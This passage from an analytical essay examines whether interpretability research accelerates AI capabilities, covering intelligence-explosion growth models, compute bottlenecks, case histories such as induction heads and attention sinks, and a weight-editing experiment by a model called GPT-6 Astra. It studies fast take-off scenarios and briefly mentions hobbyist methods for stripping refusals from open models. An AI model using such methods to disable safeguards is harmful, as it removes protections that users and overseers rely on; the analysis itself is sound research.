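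The 7 per cent depends on the numbers chosen. In Forethought's toy example, which has stronger feedback, a free doubling at the start would save 2 months out of 8, or 25 per cent. The model also assumes that the gain uses up ideas, which makes the next improvement harder to find. But transparency might open up a source of improvements that ordinary research was not drawing on. The chips could then run twice as many AI researchers, and ordinary improvements would be no harder to find than before. With the same λ and β, this would cut the time to blow-up by 34 per cent instead of 7. So a discovery about networks that engineers would soon have made by trial and error is much less worrying than an equally large one that they would never have made.

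### A large stock of chips

The growth model tracks proportions, so it leaves out another way a one-time gain could matter, which is through a hardware overhang. In a hardware overhang, companies already own enough chips for better software to produce a sudden, large increase in what AI can do. Chips take a long time to build, but a company can very quickly copy an improved program onto every chip it owns.

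In the talk at Anthropic that supplied the estimate of tenfold faster progress, Davidson said that making today's chatbots ten times cheaper to run gives customers lower prices, but doing so when AI can do all of a researcher's work is like going from 30 million workers to 300 million. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would rise to many millions within a few years.

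A one-time gain might be most dangerous just before the loop begins. Suppose an AI can do a researcher's job, but has to think for so long that it costs ten times as much as a human. Companies would use it sparingly. A tenfold efficiency gain would make it competitive with people, and companies could then run it on as many chips as they were willing to take from other uses. That would start the loop, and the stock of chips would determine the initial size of the AI research workforce. According to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If that continued for three and a half years, the same discovery would add 64 times as many AI researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning. This is a reason to prefer that transparency's gains come early, because the take-off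 would start sooner but with fewer chips.

Some gains can't spread this quickly. If a discovery improves training, developers must train a new model to benefit from it, which can take months. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to simulate AI progress from the automation of coding to superintelligence. When a 2026 update began to simulate the leading model's training run explicitly, the simulated take-offs became somewhat slower. Forethought thinks that training time would delay an explosion but probably not prevent one. For example, a developer with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could use a factor of three to finish training sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

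Forethought also mentions modifying parts of an existing system instead of retraining it. Strong transparency might make this possible, and a company could then deploy even a one-time improvement in how its models work across all its chips in days.

### Estimates of the feedback

The published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI has studied how much additional research each doubling of efficiency required in several fields. Forethought reports these central estimates:

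| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a common kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Game-playing AI, measured by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is 0.8 to 2.4. It raises this to a rough guess of 1 to 4, because improvements in training combine with improvements made afterwards and because measures of efficiency leave out entirely new abilities. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power each year to test their ideas, which would not be the case in a take-off driven by software alone.

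An r below 1 would not guarantee a slow take-off. Forethought works through a case in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r at 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet efficiency still grows about 30-fold in the first year. With r at 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on. A one-time gain saves more time in the slower case. With r at 0.7, the fifth doubling takes 100 days of ordinary research, so a discovery that produced it immediately would save 100 days. With r at 3, the same discovery would save less than a week.

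Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the analysis for language models and again got a central estimate above 1. But they don't trust the data or the model. They measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a wiring pattern in language models that owes a lot to work on vision. They also had to assume that efficiency had grown at a constant rate. That assumption now looks doubtful because a report of April 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it examined.

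Another problem is that the model counts AI researchers without accounting for how good they are. Ho and Whitfill point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. The AI Futures Project instead builds its forecasts around quality, especially research taste, which is the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results. It expects the fastest take-offs to happen when improvements in taste alone make each doubling quicker than the last. It contrasts this approach with Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which relies mainly on efficiency trends. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's work complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses from five employees of AI companies, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

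Taste is also hard to measure. In the 2026 update, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project used median values of 2.3, 2.69 and 3 for how steeply AI's taste improves. METR left taste out of its simpler model and warns that take-off could be faster than that model predicts if superhuman taste makes AI development far more efficient.

If taste matters this much, transparency might speed up a take-off by improving researchers' taste. The AI Futures Project estimates that a company's best researcher has about four times the research taste of its median researcher. If understanding networks could close part of a gap like that for every researcher, human or AI, research would speed up substantially. But an automated researcher might develop the same judgement from seeing the results of many experiments, without knowing what happens inside the network.

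The forecasters' conclusions differ less than their methods. Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. Epoch AI's author leans against one, but gives about a 15 per cent chance to a hundred-thousandfold gain in software within a year. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's simulation, using one forecaster's settings, gave a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI fully automating coding. The forecaster raised this to 30 per cent after allowing for factors the simulation left out. On any of these views, a fast take-off is likely enough to make the effect of a gain inside the loop worth worrying about. But it is still unlikely enough that the calculation for the years before it may be the one that matters.

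### Experiments as a brake

Most of the disagreement is about experiments, because millions of additional AI researchers would have to run theirs on the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the argument in a form that economists use:

research input = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power for experiments and L is thinking, both measured relative to today. Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple. ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If it is negative, each input is worth little without the other. With ρ at −0.2 and computing power held at today's level, an unlimited supply of thinking makes the L term vanish and leaves 2^5, or 32, times today's research input. This matches Forethought's figure of about 30. If ρ were −1, the limit would be only 2.

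A limit of 30 times today's rate of software progress would still allow a very fast take-off, since three decades of progress would fit into a year, but a limit of 2 would rule out most of the scenarios people worry about. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave different results.

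Ho and Whitfill use a milder formula, in which a shortage of computing power never stops progress completely but always slows it:

research input = K^(2/3) · L^(1/3)

They based the exponents on the share of research spending that goes to computing power, which they put at about two thirds. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research input by only 26 per cent, and the value of r that matters for an explosion is a third of the ordinary value. This brings all their estimates of this value below 1.

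Their figures for OpenAI since late 2022 illustrate the calculation. Each year, computing power grew by about 1.3 in natural logarithms (3.7-fold), staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold) and software efficiency by 1.1 (3-fold). The weighted growth of the inputs is ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. With fixed hardware, r falls to about 0.32. If software efficiency has instead grown 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI's author now believes, r is about 2.0, or 0.67 with fixed hardware. For r to pass 1 with fixed hardware, efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year, which is near the top of the author's range.

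Epoch AI gives a reason to think even these estimates of r are too high. In one set of experiments, the transformer design needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design, the LSTM, to reach the same performance in very small training runs. In runs with 30 times more computing power, the advantage grew to 26 times. So some of what looks like steady invention may come from using a few old inventions at larger scale, and those gains would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. The evidence is thin, because applying it to recent models means extrapolating from runs about a hundred thousand times smaller. Epoch AI also thinks that a large part of software progress comes from better training data, which may depend less on scale.

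Researchers can work around limited computing power for experiments. More efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. This helps less if the important experiments have to be as large as the latest models, because those models grow as efficiency improves. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

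The time that research takes is a separate limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. AI experiments are similar, since each stage of a training run depends on the one before. Research can therefore absorb only so many researchers at once, and the standard growth model leaves this out. If the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, an r above 1 still produces an explosion. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower or doesn't happen at all. A one-time gain that doubled the number of AI researchers would then do little, because there would be no useful work for many of them.

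### Insight in place of experiments

Limits on experiments weaken most capability gains but increase the value of learning more from each experiment. If transparency let researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, it would have the same effect as doubling the computing power for experiments. Under Ho and Whitfill's formula, this would raise research input by 59 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for doubling the number of AI researchers. Under the harsher formula, once thinking is plentiful, research input is proportional to the computing power for experiments, so learning twice as much from each experiment would double research input.

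Such savings are plausible. Davidson lists several that need only careful thought: finding a subtle bug before a run starts, stopping a run once it has given its answer, and analysing the results more thoroughly. Transparency could increase each of these savings, for instance by showing sooner that a run has failed. Trammell's factory could test many changes at once if it had an accurate enough simulator of the production line, and a good theory of what networks learn might let AI researchers do the same.

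Learning twice as much from every experiment would speed up a take-off without changing whether it accelerates, because it would raise c and leave the exponents alone. To make a take-off accelerate when it would otherwise fizzle, transparency would have to make research depend less on experiments, and so lower the exponent on computing power from two thirds. If r is 2.0 before the adjustment, as the figure of 10 times a year implies, that exponent would have to fall below one half. Forethought considers an extreme version possible, in which AI researchers short of chips give up training altogether and design AI systems explicitly. This extreme form of deliberate design would require understanding at least as deep as that needed to pass Bushnaq's test of writing GPT-2 by hand.

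A nearer-term goal would be to predict which ideas will still work at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Companies find out which ideas fail by paying for large runs. They could skip many of those runs if researchers could study a small network to learn why an idea works there and whether the reason will still apply in a network a thousand times larger. This would speed up research where it is most constrained. But the most valuable ideas may depend on behaviour that appears only in large models, in which case researchers would have to train one before they had anything to interpret.

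## Past cases in which interpretability findings shaped later models

In a 2023 forum exchange, one participant argued that good interpretability tools would be debugging tools, which are already known to speed up capability work. Another objected to the word "known" and asked for one substantial, state-of-the-art advance that transparency had decisively influenced. The example given in reply was Hyena, an alternative to the transformer published that year, provided it delivered what its designers promised.

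To meet the challenge, an advance has to be present in the best models of its time, and engineers would probably not have made it without the interpretability finding. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks there are many examples. The oldest is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image network's outputs back to parts of the picture and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. On Potts's account, this work met the challenge ten years before it was posed, but it involved an image model. For language models, the two best-documented findings are induction heads and attention sinks.

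### How an induction head copies

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, attention heads move information from one token to another. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token's query against the keys of the tokens so far, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A token's key therefore determines which queries retrieve its value.

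Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how models continue a pattern they have already seen. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Dursley":

1. In an earlier layer, a head copies into each position some information about the token before it. The position of "Dursley" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
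2. When "Mrs" appears again, a head in a later layer produces a query that matches positions preceded by "Mrs". Most of its attention goes to "Dursley".
3. The same head copies what it finds there, which makes "Dursley" a more likely next word.

The later head is the induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, because it doesn't depend on stored facts. It can also lead to worse predictions, as it does in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Models that have just acquired induction heads get worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" there, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

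Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. Both appear abruptly in the same short period early in training. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only a correlation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported the effects of removing induction heads from somewhat larger models. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) fell to chance on a test of learning patterns from context, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

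To test their explanation, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. A transformer with one layer can't form induction heads, because the first step needs a layer of its own. So they built that step in, by mixing each token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key of token j = s · (key of token j) + (1 − s) · (key of token j−1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models became able to learn in context, and deeper models acquired the ability earlier in training. The change was meant to test a theory, but making models learn sooner may also be a capability gain, and other researchers later developed similar changes to improve capabilities.

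### H3 and Hyena

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by updating a running summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why.

They trained small models on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, it saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and had to answer "2". Attention solved both tasks perfectly. One existing state space model scored 36 per cent on the first and 86 per cent on the second, and another scored 7 and 78. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens that are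 far apart. They designed a layer called H3 to supply both:

output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are the query, key and value. The shift delays the keys so that each value is paired with the key of the token before it, as in the first step of an induction head. The memory stores these pairs, and multiplying by Q retrieves a stored value when the current token matches its key. H3 scored 100 and 99.8 per cent on the two tasks.

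Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary text and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better.

| Design | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (an earlier design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

A standard transformer scored 20.6, and H3 without attention closed most of the gap. The best model kept two attention layers, but the older design with those two layers was almost as good, so they apparently provided most of the benefit the new layer was designed to add. The H3 hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer, but that speed comes from the running summary, which state space models had before anyone studied induction heads.

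In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made harder versions of the same tasks and used them to choose between designs. Their layer, Hyena, uses no attention. With 355 million parameters, it matched a transformer's perplexity using 20 per cent less training computation, and on texts of 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention. The 20 per cent saving is a 1.25-fold gain in software efficiency, which equals about five weeks of normal progress if efficiency grows tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess.

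*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, described H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but predicted that neither design would become the state of the art. Lawrence Chan replied that other designers had credited interpretability before, but that as far as he knew, no such advance had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up at larger scale.

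Chan's reply still looks right about H3 and Hyena as complete designs, but one part of H3 lasted. Allen-Zhu (2025) notes in *Physics of Language Models* that several later alternatives to attention, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, follow H3 in using a short convolution, which is a learned weighted sum over a token and the few tokens before it. Developers now often build hybrids that alternate attention layers with layers of these newer types, which need less compute. In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) found induction circuits in such hybrids, including the released model Qwen3.5-4B. The non-attention layers carry information about the preceding token into the key, and the attention layer after them does the lookup. When Cheng and colleagues disrupted the first step in Qwen3.5-4B and then restored only the key, the model recovered 98 per cent of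 the lost performance.

Allen-Zhu's experiments suggest why the hybrids keep attention. In one test, a model reads five people's birth years, separated by unrelated text, and must then give the first person's. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, a Gated DeltaNet model with 8 billion parameters got 68 per cent right, against 98 per cent for a transformer of the same size that had scored slightly lower on standard benchmarks. The tasks that H3 solved were at most 30 tokens long, and Fu and colleagues trained models specifically on them. Learning to retrieve from ordinary text is evidently harder. Allen-Zhu argues that what an architecture learns in training matters far more than what it could do in principle.

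H3 meets the 2023 challenge's requirement of decisive influence, since its designers built it to pass tests taken from interpretability research. It doesn't meet the other requirement, because the strongest models that use its ideas still use attention, which H3 was meant to replace.

### Building the first step into attention

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company Baichuan, kept attention but modified it to make induction easier. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, they observed that many researchers had analysed induction heads but few had used the analysis to modify the transformer. Their change mixes each token's key with the preceding token's key, much as Olsson and colleagues had done, and does the same with the values. It adds four learned numbers per head and allows a single layer to perform induction, which normally takes two.

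With 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the modified model averaged 38.6 on eight benchmarks, against 36.5 for the standard design. With 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the averages were 38.8 and 38.1. The benefit may fade with scale, but the larger and smaller models also differed in training length and learning rate, and Xu and colleagues ran most experiments only once. The change made no difference when they tested it on memorising fixed sequences of three tokens, a task induction heads don't help with. This is some evidence that the gains elsewhere came through the mechanism they intended.

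Baichuan then used a short convolution on keys and values in a released medical model with 14 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The model's report, *Baichuan-M1* (2025), cites the earlier paper for the claim that the convolution helps in-context learning. In a smaller test model, removing the convolution lowered the average score on common-sense benchmarks from 62.5 to 59.7 and the score for finding a fact in a long text from 93.6 to 88.4. This is the clearest case of a finding about a circuit leading to a product, though a specialised model of this size was not the state of the art.

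There is better evidence for larger models. Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers, which add a weighted sum of the current token and the three before it at up to four places in each layer of a transformer. Together with a change to how the model encodes positions, they let a transformer with 8 billion parameters reach the same score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, with about 30 per cent fewer training tokens. If progress is tenfold a year, that saving equals about eight weeks of progress. It showed no sign of shrinking as models grew. Allen-Zhu also points out that two much larger open models, Inkling with 975 billion parameters and Marin with 535 billion, have since added short convolutions, so a later version of the idea seems to have carried over to larger models.

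But engineers would probably have found this structure without interpretability. *Baichuan-M1* acknowledges that an automated architecture search had already found it in 2021, the same year that Anthropic's researchers first described induction heads. That search produced Primer, which applies a short convolution to queries, keys and values. In 2019 Olah had asked whether deliberate design could beat this sort of search, and here the search was at least as quick. Allen-Zhu arrived at Canon layers in a third way, by training small models on artificial tasks and comparing how well they learned, which shows what a design can do without examining its internals. Interpretability did contribute an explanation of why mixing neighbouring tokens helps, and Baichuan's engineers acted on it, but at least two other methods led to nearly the same design.

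### Attention sinks

The second finding began as an oddity. A head computes a score s for each token and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so they must be assigned somewhere even when no token is relevant. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues reported that language models often put a lot of attention on the first token, whatever that token is, and called this an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of later research, explains that the initial tokens are the most stable place for surplus attention because only they are visible from every later position.

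Xiao and colleagues applied the finding at once, in a method called StreamingLLM. A model that reads a long text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of memory. Engineers would like to discard the old ones, but without the first few tokens the heads lose their sink and the quality of the output collapses. StreamingLLM therefore keeps the first few tokens along with the most recent ones. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) lists memory saving and the generation of long texts among the areas where researchers have since used the discovery. The finding was more clearly decisive here than in the other cases, since without it there would be little reason to keep those particular tokens. The method reduces the memory needed to handle long inputs, but it doesn't let the model recall anything from the text it has discarded.

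Other researchers tried to remove the need for a sink. In 2023, Miller proposed changing the denominator of the formula, for example by adding 1, so that the weights can add up to less than 1 and a head can mostly switch itself off. OpenAI put a learned term of this kind into every attention head of gpt-oss, the models whose weights it released in August 2025. Darcet and colleagues also found in 2023 that image transformers use redundant tokens in a similar way. Potts counts the resulting "register tokens", which helped image models, among the improvements due to interpretability.

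A gate is the other solution. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple version, in which each head's output is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1:

gate = σ(x · w)

Here x is the model's internal activity at the current token, w is a set of learned weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is close to 0, the head contributes almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are.

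*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) tested gates in models with up to 15 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which reviews the results, a separate gate for each head cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, while a gate shared between heads cut it only to 30.1 per cent. When the researchers extended the input beyond the training length, to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-text ability, against 31.7 without the gate. Alibaba then used gated attention in Qwen3-Next.

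That is the largest improvement in any of these cases, and it reached a family of leading open models, so gated attention comes closest to meeting the challenge. It is less clear whether the finding was decisive. Qiu and colleagues arrived at their gate by trial and error, training models with many different gates and comparing them, and they credit other effects of the gate besides the loss of the sink. Gates are also a very old device in neural networks, and Bondarenko and colleagues had added one to attention in 2023. Engineers clearly learned what to measure from the research on sinks, which has since given them a reason to use gates. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, for example, adds a gate specifically to reduce attention sinks.

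The explanation also came after the improvement, so it helps make sense of a successful design but did not produce it. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes the reason for the gains as still unclear and proposes an explanation. If a head puts 95 per cent of its attention on a first token that contributes almost nothing, only 5 per cent is left for the rest of the text, so the head's output shrinks to about a twentieth. The sink was therefore already working as a gate, which the network had developed during training. An explicit gate does the same job more directly.

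The results may not carry over to current products. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* points out that the evidence comes from one 15-billion-parameter model with standard attention and contexts of at most 128,000 tokens, whereas developers now deploy different architectures with longer contexts.

### An attempt that did not pay off

Published cases overrepresent successes, because researchers seldom write papers about insights that led nowhere. Cheng and colleagues did report one such insight. After working out how hybrids prepare the key for an induction circuit, they set the starting weights of some heads to favour information about the preceding token, hoping the circuit would form more easily. In small models built for the purpose, the circuit did form more easily and recall improved.

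They then tried the same starting weights in ordinary training, with three runs at each of two model sizes. The part of the circuit that matches queries to keys became stronger in all six runs, but perplexity did not reliably change. On average, it rose by 1.65 in models with 79 million parameters and fell by 1.95 in models with 318 million, and both differences were within the noise. In the smaller models, recall of distant tokens improved while recall of nearby ones got worse. The researchers understood the circuit well enough to strengthen it on purpose, but the models were no better overall. This is probably because training builds induction circuits anyway, so a head start helps less than the theory suggests.

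This null result is weak evidence about large models. Allen-Zhu found that the gains from Canon layers were generally indistinguishable from noise at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for university experiments. The gains showed up clearly only with ten times as much training. If Cheng and colleagues' method had a benefit of similar size, their experiments could easily have missed it.

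### The limits of case histories

Citations show that a finding influenced later work, but not whether that influence was necessary. Fu and colleagues certainly used the work on induction heads, but to know whether the field would be behind without it, we would have to know what they and their competitors would have tried instead. Short convolutions are unusual because an independent discovery of them is on record. Most designs have no such record, but that proves little, since researchers rarely publish a discovery that someone else has already made.

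There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. H3, Hyena, the Baichuan work and Cheng and colleagues' initialisation all go back to a single finding. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* had the impression that every paper using interpretability to advance capability relied on Anthropic's research on transformer circuits. Four papers that draw on one discovery are weaker evidence of how often interpretability produces useful results than four separate discoveries would be. The count also depends on how broadly interpretability is defined. Potts includes the improved methods for encoding word order that helped make very long inputs possible, because they came from careful study of how transformers behave, and calls this interpretability "in a broad sense". On a definition that broad, nearly all good engineering involves some interpretability, and the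 challenge becomes too easy to meet.

Secrecy also limits the evidence. All the cases above are public because academics, or companies that release their models' weights, described them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish their best training methods. If one of them had used a finding about a model's internals to cut its training costs by a third, it would have a strong reason to keep that secret. The public record could miss the most important successes. It also leaves out these companies' failures, which are probably more numerous, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the published one.

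A low success rate would not make interpretability unusual. Chan warned in the 2023 reply that few capability advances last, whatever their source. When asked which additions to neural networks had survived scaling, apart from attention, a participant in the same discussion named only residual connections, better position encodings and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Engineers have proposed a vast number of changes to the transformer, and almost none have lasted. A fair comparison would count the proposals from interpretability and from elsewhere, and the share of each that lasted. Nobody seems to have done this. Without that comparison, one or two partial survivors could be a poor record or an excellent one. Even a proper count could miss what matters most, because a few findings may account for most of the impact.

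The first leading models built to avoid attention sinks came about two years after the sinks were discovered. Short convolutions appeared in models with hundreds of billions of parameters about four years after Primer and the first description of induction heads. The savings in training were worth only weeks of progress. AI agents could shorten the delays considerably, since people presumably spent much of that time reading, reimplementing and testing one another's ideas.

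These cases are much weaker evidence about strong transparency than about weak transparency, because none of them involved strong transparency. Researchers understood one circuit and one odd behavior of attention heads, but almost nothing else about how the models worked. Even this little understanding led to modest gains, which supports the view that weak transparency already helps capability a bit. But the cases provide hardly any evidence about the effects of understanding a whole model, and direct experiments on models' internals are a better guide to those effects than history.

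## Experiments that raise performance by reading or changing a model's internals

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT, 2 November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, made a much smaller model better at mathematics by editing its weights, without being allowed to train it. The small model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 873 million weights. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of them, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The researchers predicted that language models reasoning about weights would soon do the work of today's training algorithms.

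If one model can do this to another in a day, the second and third claims look much stronger. But the edit may have raised Qwen's score either by giving it a new ability or by elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Elicitation can make a model far more useful, but the gains stop once the model performs as well as its existing abilities allow.

### How Astra's edit works

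Qwen3.5-0.8B has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this mode it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On 93 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without giving an answer. Astra could load the weights in a Python session and run the model on up to 50 batches of text or practice problems.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed what Astra did from its published logs:

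1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a piece of productive reasoning and a version of it that went round in circles.
2. It ran Qwen on all eight texts and recorded the internal activity at one layer. It subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones. The difference is a direction, u, in which the activity shifts when the model loops.
3. It edited two layers, 15 and 19, so that they would push the activity the other way.

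The third step relies on how these layers produce their output. Each has a matrix with 3,584 columns, and the output is a weighted sum of the columns. A column that points partly along u pushes the model towards looping whenever it is active. Astra changed columns as follows:

new column = old column − α × (overlap of the column with u) × u

With α at 1, the column loses its part along u and stops contributing to loops. With α at 6, a column that used to add 1 unit of u subtracts 5 units instead, so it pushes the model out of loops. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

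| Columns changed in layers 15 and 19 | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All | 1 | 33% |
| All | 2 | 43% |
| All | 3 | 48% |
| The 64 in each layer that wrote most of u on looping text | 6 | 55% |

As a control, Astra tried a random direction in place of u, which gave only 12.5 per cent. The version in the last row became the final edit. It cut the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the limit from 93 to 33 per cent. It also raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent.

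### An ability that was already there

The same model does about as well without any edit when thinking mode is off, which is the default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a rerun by a reader who first reproduced the low score, at 7.2 per cent, then turned thinking off and kept the same token limit. The unedited model then scored between 44.0 and 51.7 per cent, depending on how answers are counted. Only 6 of its 2,000 answers hit the token limit, compared with about 1,860 in thinking mode.

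In a second rerun, Jonathan Coletti tested the edited model with thinking off. It scored 2.2 percentage points lower than the unedited model on MATH-500 (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.1 to 4.3 points lower) and slightly lower on GSM8K and IFEval. So someone using the model in its default mode would have gained nothing from the edit and probably lost a little.

Takehi and colleagues replied, correctly, that turning thinking off doesn't fix the weights. They had also said in the body of their post that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out", and their control supports this. They gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Astra had no such fault to remove, and Gemma's score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

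This is a clear case of elicitation. The sixfold figure mostly reflects how badly thinking mode was broken, so it would be wrong to count it in a growth model as a gain in software efficiency. Users could already get answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, with far fewer tokens, by changing a setting.

### Did Astra understand the model or search?

Astra did some of both, and Barry's timings suggest the proportions. Of the roughly 10 hours the edit took, Astra spent 15 minutes finding the direction u and about 8 hours working out by trial and error which columns to change and by how much. The amount of testing Astra could do also seems to have mattered a great deal. With 10 or 25 batches instead of 50, its edits left more than 86 per cent of answers running to the limit, and the scores were only 12.3 and 14.1 per cent. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that Astra had one run at each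 budget, so nobody knows how much of this difference is luck.

Barry then replaced the 8 hours with a standard calculation. Let v be a list with one number per column, which says how much of u to add to that column, and let h be how active the columns are at a given token. The edit adds v · h units of u to the model's activity at that token. A good v should push hard against u at looping tokens and do almost nothing at productive ones, so Barry looked for the v that satisfies

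v · h ≤ −δ at looping tokens, and |v · h| ≤ ε at productive tokens

while making the sum of the absolute values of v as small as possible. No v satisfies every condition in practice, so the calculation charges a penalty for each violation. This is a linear program, which computers solve routinely, and it took about a minute per solution. The resulting edit scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, against 50.9 for Astra's in the same test, and changed an eighth as many weights.

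So a minute of optimisation could replace most, but not all, of Astra's work. Barry used the two layers that Astra had chosen, and the 51.7 per cent also relied on Astra's direction. When Barry instead computed a direction from the model's real looping and productive answers, the score fell to 47.8 per cent. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also found that Astra's invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output. This may be because each pair of invented texts differs in little except the looping, while real looping answers differ from productive ones in many other ways, such as how hard the problem was. Writing pairs that isolate looping in this way takes some understanding of what one is looking for.

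But researchers already had this kind of understanding. Wang and colleagues show that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established method of changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. Astra's prompt had also mentioned looping as a possible problem, but not how to fix it. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a competent researcher would have taken the same steps, which resemble the ones hobbyists use to stop open models refusing requests. He compares editing weights to editing a compiled program by hand, which is possible, though programmers normally change the source code and recompile it. He expects AI to speed up research mainly by improving training.

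Astra found a direction that correlated with Qwen's looping and pushed against it until the looping mostly stopped. Nobody had to know how Qwen does algebra, or even why it loops. The experiment seems to show that a useful repair can require little understanding, far short of strong transparency.

### What ordinary training achieves

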